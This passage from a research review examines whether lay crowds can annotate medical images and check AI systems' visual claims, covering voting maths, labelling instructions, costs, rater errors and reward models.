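A simple calculation shows roughly how similar they need to be. Suppose three readers make independent errors on yes-or-no questions. The best is right with probability p, and the other two with probability q. The majority beats the best reader if

p / (1 − p) < (q / (1 − q))².

If the two weaker readers are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of all three beats the best reader only if that reader is right less than about 84% of the time. The majority is right 83% of the time when the best reader is right 80% of the time, but only 87% when the best reader is right 90% of the time. These figures assume that readers make errors independently. Real readers share some errors, which makes the vote less useful.

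Lay crowds often fail to meet this condition. In the skin lesion contest, participants' accuracy varied so widely that a vote among everyone who saw an image did no better than the answer of the person with the best record. Giving lay annotators votes equal to a specialist's could also make the diagnosis worse than the specialist's alone.

Pooling also makes results depend less on which doctor reads the image. Kurvers and colleagues (2021) found that pooling five experts' decisions reduced the variation in sensitivity by 52% in breast cancer diagnosis and 54% in skin cancer diagnosis. A crowd that matches one specialist might have done worse than another specialist, so comparing crowds with panels of specialists would give a more stable result.

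Later studies of written or acted cases found similar benefits. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* (Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues, 2023) used 1,333 cases, each diagnosed independently by ten people. Single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time and groups of ten 76%. *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard, Kämmer and colleagues, 2024) found a benefit among general practitioners, using simulated groups drawn from two earlier studies. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) reports that even groups of two did better than individuals. Groups of non-specialists also beat single specialists, but this is the same uneven comparison as in the image studies.

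A small panel of experts might have beaten the crowd in the lung study. If three experts were each right 80.8% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Experts share some errors too, so the real figure would probably be between 81% and 90%. The crowd's score falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the published results which group would win.

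### Clearer instructions and quality checks

Researchers can change the instructions they give annotators more easily than they can change how hard an image is. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions by asking 708 Mechanical Turk workers and 156 employees of four image-labeling companies to outline surgical instruments in video frames from keyhole operations.

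Each annotator received one of three sets of slides. The shortest had 168 words. The middle one had 446 and covered some rare cases and counterexamples. The longest had 961 and also included pictures.

Longer written instructions made no clear difference. Adding pictures reduced the number of severe errors, meaning outlines that missed the instrument entirely, by 14% to 52% depending on the provider. Compared with the shortest instructions, the version with pictures cut the odds of a severe error by 63%. It didn't make outlines significantly more accurate once an annotator had found the instrument. Hi-Seg, the nodule tool, had the opposite effect, improving people's outlines but not their ability to find the right structure, so a project could reasonably use both.

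The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, because the version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the longer text-only version. The providers also received the three versions in the same order, so supervisors at the companies could have learned from the earlier rounds, even though different people worked with each version.

The companies also employ experienced staff who check and correct the annotators' work before delivery. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, compared the outlines before and after this check. With the two more detailed sets of instructions, checking didn't change the median Dice score at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Most severe errors remained, probably in part because the checkers had the same instructions as the annotators and so overlooked the same things. Checking was more useful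 for difficult images, such as those with dark or overlapping instruments, and Rädsch and colleagues suggest concentrating it there.

The choice of provider mattered more. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, even though the workers had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a 98% approval rate. The companies delivered no spam and cost between about a quarter and four-fifths as much. They are an obvious alternative now that Mechanical Turk has closed. But prices depend on the project, and confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from naming the companies, so other researchers can't easily check the comparison.

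No doctors took part as annotators, and a metal instrument is easier to recognise than most diseases. The experiments show how to get better work from lay annotators, but not whether better instructions would let them match specialists on a medical question. The optic disc task would be a good test, since its researchers blamed the instructions.

### What the systematic reviews criticise

Poor reporting makes it hard to tell why some crowds succeed and others fail. A third of the 57 papers that Ørting and colleagues surveyed don't give enough information to work out how many people annotated each image. Few papers report pilot experiments or explain choices such as the number of annotators. Rädsch and colleagues found in 2022 that 76% of recent competitions registered with MICCAI, the main society for medical image computing, hadn't reported their labelling instructions.

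Many of the experiments are also small. In Ørting and colleagues' survey, 5% of the papers used fewer than 10 images, 70% used between 10 and 1,000, and 22% used more than 1,000.

Only one of the 57 papers reported that crowdsourcing couldn't always work for its task, which was finding dividing cells in tissue images. Ørting and colleagues say that, in their experience, setting up such a project is harder than the published successes suggest.

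Petrović and colleagues complain that too few studies compare crowds with anyone else. Of the 43 studies they reviewed, five report results for both crowds and experts, and the experts did better in all five on accuracy, sensitivity or Dice score. The smallest gap was between Dice scores of 0.85 for experts and 0.82 for the crowd. In the study with the largest gap in accuracy, experts were right 92% of the time and the crowd 72% to 77%. Petrović and colleagues still conclude that crowds are "not much worse" than experts, partly because researchers simplify the crowd's task. The five studies are too few and too varied in their tasks and measures to settle the question, but they don't support the claim that crowds usually match experts.

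The same review rates the studies' quality as high and gives 18 of them full marks. Its seven questions cover topics such as aims, recruitment and analysis, but none is specifically about whether the reference standard was sound. A study that scored its crowd against one expert's opinion could therefore still get full marks.

### What crowd labels cost

Researchers usually report what they paid the crowd. In the large retinal study, ten readings of one photograph cost $1.20 in total, and the lung contest paid about 46 cents in prizes per clip. Tasks that require more work cost more. One project in Petrović and colleagues' review paid $282 for labels on whole images, which took four hours, and $2,820 for labels on cell nuclei, which took 472 hours.

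Training also adds to the cost. In another study from the same review, 51 untrained workers cost $84 and finished in 40 minutes. Nineteen workers trained with slides cost $238 and took 28 hours, while 17 trained by video cost $213 and took 18 days. Sensitivity rose from 81% without training to 92% with slides and 97% with video. Specificity rose from 67% without training to 71% with slides but fell to 58% with video, so the video-trained workers had the highest rate of false alarms.

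These figures leave out the specialists who prepare known-answer items and check the crowd's work. In the lung study, experts spent about ten hours labeling clips, roughly what one expert would have needed to label the entire collection. About half of that time went into test clips, which a routine project might not need, and the rest would have been little time for a collection of 100,000 clips.

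The size at which a crowd starts to save specialist time is easy to estimate. Suppose a specialist first labels K known-answer images and later checks a share f of the remaining N images. Without the crowd, the specialist would read all N. If every reading takes equally long, the crowd saves time only when

N > K / (1 − f).

The retinal study used 600 photographs with known answers to decide how much weight to give each worker's judgments. At its high-sensitivity cut-off, and with disease in one eye in ten, the crowd would flag about 37% of new photographs. If a specialist had to grade the first 600 and check every flagged photograph, the crowd would save the specialist time only on a collection of more than about 950 new photographs.

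With the later batches included, the crowd's readings in that study cost about $3.33 per photograph. The crowd would spare the specialist about 63% of the readings, so each reading saved would cost about $5.30, not counting the cost of the known-answer photographs. Crowdsourcing is therefore worthwhile only if a specialist's reading costs more than that.

Crowdsourcing saves less expert time when the experts work quickly. In the trachoma study, a skilled grader reviewed 196 flagged eyelid photographs in about 30 minutes. At that pace, the grader could have read all 1,150 photographs in the half of the collection they came from in about three hours. The crowd saved roughly two and a half hours of skilled work, but setting the crowd's cut-off had required expert labels for all 1,150 photographs.

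## What the evidence implies for checking AI systems' claims about images

The annotators in these experiments chose a label or drew an outline, but people who check AI systems often have to judge sentences. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates free text. This text contains visual claims, which are statements about what an image shows, such as "this retina has haemorrhages". Developers train and test such models partly on human ratings, but many raters can't tell whether a medical or scientific claim is true.

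Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for such a model. During training, its scores steer the vision-language model towards answers that people would rate highly. After training, it can pick the best of several draft answers or replace human judges in an evaluation. A rater's mistake can therefore affect many answers that no person rates.

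Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors can't reliably judge unaided. Lay annotation of medical images raises the same problem on a small scale.

### How rating a claim differs from labelling an image

Tilly's players chose among three buckets, so the researchers could count their choices. A written description has no fixed list of answers. It may contain five statements, four of them true, and two raters who both reject it may object to different statements.

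A fluent description may also persuade people. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which used only text, lay participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated even inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

Medical training makes people less likely to accept an AI system's wrong suggestions, but they still accept some. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul, in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with a language model's suggestions and reasons. Higher-quality reasons multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71, while greater expertise multiplied them by 0.54. In one case, four of five readers accepted the wrong tumour type after reading a well-written argument for it.

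Raters can agree on which answer is better without agreeing on which facts are wrong. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and a chatbot's written answers to 70 questions about medicines. Each preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, and their agreement about errors was weak (alpha 0.49). A reward model trained on preferences like these would learn to favour the physicians' answers but not necessarily to detect the errors.

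Serious errors may also be rare. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one critical error in 4.6% of the AI-generated reports, compared with 3.0% of the original ones. If a rater caught 80% of such reports and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, then among 1,000 AI reports they would flag about 37 with critical errors and 95 without, so nearly three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. A rater who approved every report would be right about 95% of the time.

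### Splitting one claim into questions

A model might describe a retinal photograph as "moderate retinopathy with exudates near the macula". The macula is the central part of the retina, which provides sharp vision. A rater who has to accept or reject the whole description must judge the severity of the retinopathy, the presence of exudates and their location all at once, so it makes sense to ask about each separately.

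| Part of the claim | Question for lay annotators | What the retinal results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Are there yellow deposits? | Promising, since workers recognised eyes with conspicuous exudates as abnormal |
| Location | Is any deposit inside the circle around the macula? | Possible, since workers' boxes overlapped moderately with an expert's |
| Grade | Is the disease mild, moderate or severe? | Poor, since only about half of single answers were right with four options |

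Lay annotators can be wrong even about whether an abnormality is present. They may see yellow deposits correctly without knowing whether they are exudates, just as workers in the retinal studies mistook harmless moles for disease. A claim that an eye has no abnormalities is much harder to check, because one faint dot can make it false.

None of the retinal studies had annotators judge where a lesion lay in relation to the macula, so the suggestion about location is an extrapolation. It also depends on someone defining "near" and marking that area on the image. If software puts the circle in the wrong place, every annotator will make the same mistake.

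Agreement between the crowd and the AI on the grade would be weak evidence that the grade is right. Workers tended to call every diseased eye moderate, so they would probably confirm a grade of "moderate" whether or not it was correct. A specialist should check the grade and know which scale the model used, because the same eye can have different grades on different scales.

The order of the questions matters too, because wrong advice did more harm in Xu and colleagues' experiment when people saw it first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* adds that people, even physicians, deferred particularly strongly to written explanations shown first. Annotators should therefore say whether they see yellow deposits before they read the claim.

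Showing people the AI's advice in parts may not help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice less often when it was split up. Adding explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%) but had no measurable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice. The improvement was small, but it is a more encouraging result for explanations than the one from dermatology.

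Questions based on a claim also can't reveal what the claim leaves out. If the photograph also shows dangerous new vessels, all three parts of the claim could be correct and the description would still be unsafe. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, report that seven AI systems all missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. Asking lay annotators to mark anything abnormal could expose some omissions, but the optic disc results suggest that they would also mark many healthy features.

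False additions are easier to check because the annotator knows what to look for. They may also be common when models write for the public. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) tested models on plain-language descriptions of medical images. Of the clinical qualities it scored, the models consistently did best on completeness and worst on factual correctness.

### Planting errors to measure raters

Researchers can use items with known answers to measure how well each rater catches false claims, if enough of the claims are false. At an error rate of 4.6%, only about five of 100 ordinary reports would contain a critical error, so researchers would need to plant more errors.

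In *Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used software to modify, remove, add or swap details in scientific images, and ten domain experts checked the results. The team gave the 400 more advanced items in the final set full expert annotation and the 1,200 simpler ones a lighter check. Current AI models did poorly at finding and correcting the errors.

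Researchers could make the same four changes to a description. In the retinal example, they could change "moderate" to "severe", delete the exudates, add a haemorrhage, or swap the left and right eyes. But planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so researchers would also need to test raters on real mistakes. They would need to score each kind of question separately, because someone who recognises exudates may still be unable to grade the disease.

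The known answers must also be right, and public labels are a risky source. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from CheXpert, a widely used collection whose labels come from the text of radiology reports. One radiologist rejected the label on 61 images and the other on 60. At least one disagreed with the label on 70 images, and the original written report supported the radiologists on 64 of those. The sample was not representative, so the error rate across the whole collection may be lower. But a project that scored raters against such labels could exclude its most accurate raters. As the knee X-ray study showed, the choice of labels can also change how helpful an AI assistant appears.

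### When raters agree on a wrong answer

Sending specialists only the claims on which annotators disagree, as Duggan and colleagues suggested for lung ultrasound, seems an efficient use of specialists' time. But this would miss any wrong answer that the annotators agree on.

Suppose each of five raters has only a 20% chance of judging a misleading claim correctly, and a specialist sees the claim only if fewer than four raters agree. At least four will then agree on the wrong verdict 74% of the time, so the specialist never sees most of these errors. The retinal collection contained images that most raters judged wrongly.

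The remedy is to send specialists a random sample of the undisputed claims as well. If 2% of undisputed verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Finding one shows only that a problem exists, and the specialist then has to find out which other images it affects.

Replacing the raters with several AI models doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. In *ClinEdge*, most of the seven systems chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases. All seven failed the same 11 of the 32 cases. If each had failed independently at the average rate of 79%, there would have been only about six cases that all seven failed. Some of the difference arises because some cases are harder than others, but a second opinion matters most on hard cases.

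A single specialist may not settle a disputed claim either. In the chest X-ray study, at least one of three radiologists wanted to correct the AI-generated report in 369 cases, but more than one agreed on a correction in only 74 of them. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, experts at first disagreed about a chatbot's explanation of a trauma report, but all rated it inaccurate after a structured review found that it had left out a critical safety point.

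### What a large lay set adds to a small specialist one

Specialists can label a small sample to measure the bias in a much larger set of lay ratings. Suppose lay raters accept 90% of 10,000 claims made by an AI system. On another 400 claims that both groups judge, lay raters again accept 90%, but specialists accept 82%. The best estimate of the AI's accuracy is then about 82%, the lay figure minus the eight-point difference.

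The lay ratings add little here. Suppose the groups disagree on 12% of the shared claims, with lay raters accepting 10% that specialists reject and rejecting 2% that specialists accept. The 400 specialist ratings alone would give a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. Adding the 10,000 lay ratings would reduce it to about 1.7, as would adding about 100 more specialist ratings.

The benefit grows quickly as lay raters improve. If lay raters and specialists disagreed on only 4% of claims (3% in one direction and 1% in the other), the same 10,000 lay ratings would be as useful as nearly 600 additional specialist ratings. Projects should therefore measure agreement between the two groups on a small shared set of claims before paying for a large set of lay ratings.

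This method estimates average accuracy but doesn't show which individual claims are wrong. Klöckner and colleagues' proposal to refine crowd-trained software on a few better labels might help identify those claims, but it is untested.

### How shared errors could reach a reward model

Many reward models give each answer a score, r, and assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

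P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is the same formula as the Rasch model, with scores in place of ability and difficulty. Suppose A is true and B is false. If raters make scattered mistakes and choose A 70% of the time, A's score will be higher than B's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, so the reward model will still rank the true answer first.

Suppose most raters believe a harmless mole in the eye is a sign of disease, so 70% choose the false answer, B. The reward model scores B higher by 0.85, and collecting more ratings makes its estimate of that gap more precise without correcting the order.

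Using the reward model to choose between drafts can magnify the error. Suppose one draft in ten calls the mole a sign of disease, and the reward model always scores such drafts highest. If the system writes 16 independent drafts and keeps the one with the best score, it has a 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, chance of keeping a false one. Without the reward model, the chance would be 10%.

This chain of events is an inference, because no study seems to have traced a lay crowd's errors about medical images through a reward model into a vision-language model's answers. The nearest evidence is the Tilly classifier, which was no more accurate than the crowd whose labels it learned from. But the network trained on paid workers' outlines of the eye did much better than those outlines, so training can average out some mistakes.

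Ratings from doctors can contain shared errors too. For *Med-RewardBench*, three general practitioners with four to five years' experience compared pairs of AI answers to 1,026 questions about images, including tissue slides. General practitioners don't normally read tissue slides, so this report doesn't count them as specialists for those images. Ding and colleagues note that at least two of the three agreed on every answer in a sample of uncertain cases, which is bound to happen when three people choose between two options.

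### What researchers have tested directly

No published study seems to have asked lay people and specialists to rate the same AI-written claims about medical images and scored each group's combined ratings against an independent standard. The closest is Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, but its lay participants used AI advice to judge moles and didn't rate the AI's claims.

Research on physicians gives reason for caution. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in its title. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested different explanation formats on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed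 20 cases with images.

According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. Information about the explanation's quality may be more useful. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) found that showing people quality scores, including one for how faithfully an explanation describes the image, can reduce over-reliance.

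AI assistance didn't solve the problem for the lay annotators in the lung nodule and knee X-ray studies either. Another option is to have raters compare the AI's claims with an existing description of the image instead of reading the image themselves. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), two people with medical backgrounds, one of them a student, mainly compared the models' answers with existing radiology reports or captions. The study argues that this didn't require a radiologist or pathologist. Lay people might manage parts of such a task, since checking whether two texts both mention a fracture is easier than finding one in an image. But a specialist must already have described the image, and the raters will repeat any mistake in that description.

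### How current models compare with specialists

Models have improved quickly at reading difficult images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested them on 50 expert-level cases in September 2025. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported a new result on the same cases.

| Who answered | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
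| Gemini 3.0 Pro, November 2025 | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | 30% |

The second version of the test has 200 cases and also takes confidence into account. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the best models came close to the radiologists. A full paper detailing the method has not yet been published.

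*ClinEdge* reports much worse results. Its seven AI systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, passed only 21% of 224 evaluations and showed no sign of doubt in their wrong answers. But doctors had chosen the 32 cases, most of them orthopaedic, because they expected AI systems to fail on them, so the result is weak evidence of how the systems perform on ordinary images. No specialists were tested on the cases, so there is no human score for comparison. One surgeon led both the case selection and the grading, though a panel of 19 physicians reviewed his work. One author works for FutrBridge, which invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases.

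Six of the *ClinEdge* scenarios appeared both as multiple-choice and as open questions. The verdict on the same system changed between the two formats in 16 of 42 comparisons. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation from one answer to the next, but a model's multiple-choice score is an unreliable guide to its free-text claims.

AI models seem to have more trouble reading images than reasoning about them. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that models did markedly worse on real consultations than on public tests, mostly because they missed or misread visual features. In Song's chest study, GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when given radiologists' descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right in 27% when given the images. Because the models differed, the whole gap can't be attributed to the descriptions.

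None of these tests included a lay crowd, so they can't show whether today's general-purpose models read images better than lay annotators do. Specialised software had already outperformed crowds on skin lesions and protein locations.

### Who rates the answers now

Developers and researchers recruit specialists to evaluate medical models. For *Lingshu* (2025), two radiologists with 12 and seven years' experience rated anonymous answers from three models on 50 diagnosis cases and 50 reports. For *ClinFusion* (2026), six board-certified radiologists ranked reports from four systems without knowing which system had produced each one. Centaur also offers contracts to specialists.

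These examples concern small evaluations. They don't show who rates the much larger sets of answers that companies use to train commercial models, so they don't establish that specialists have replaced lay raters.

### Whether models will replace lay annotators

The case for replacement rests on speed, cost and how closely models can match human graders. In *RadJEPA* (2026), two clinical annotators and three language models graded 500 AI-generated chest X-ray reports. The models' majority grade was within one point of the human grade 94% of the time. Models may also learn when to defer to someone else. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested a training method that makes a model's stated confidence match its accuracy. The method cut wrong recommendations on one difficult set of questions from 76 to 25 per 100 patients for one model and from 80 to 20 for another, because the models abstained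 when their confidence was low.

Agreement between graders means less if they mostly compare a new report with an existing one, because that tests how well they read text more than how well they interpret images. Automatic scores can also be poor substitutes for specialists. *ClinFusion* compared 11 of them, and the best picked the radiologists' favourite of four reports only 55.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Med-RewardBench*, even the most advanced commercial models agreed only moderately with the doctors, and some medical models did little better than chance. Those models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may do better.

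The strongest reason to keep people involved is that they may make different mistakes from the models. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no claims, and a second model is wrong on eight of the same claims and two others. Sending every disagreement between them to a specialist would reveal only two of the first model's errors. Replacing the second model with a lay crowd that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the first model's, would reveal eight, but the specialist would have to check 26 claims instead of four.

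That advantage disappears if the same images mislead both the crowd and the model, or if crowd members get their answers from an AI. For simple questions about visible features, models will probably replace most lay annotators once tests establish their accuracy on the relevant kind of image. An independent check is worth paying for where models tend to fail together, but only if a sample of specialist answers shows that the crowd doesn't also fail there.

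Specialists' ability to judge images without AI may also need protection. The Decoder mentions a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%.
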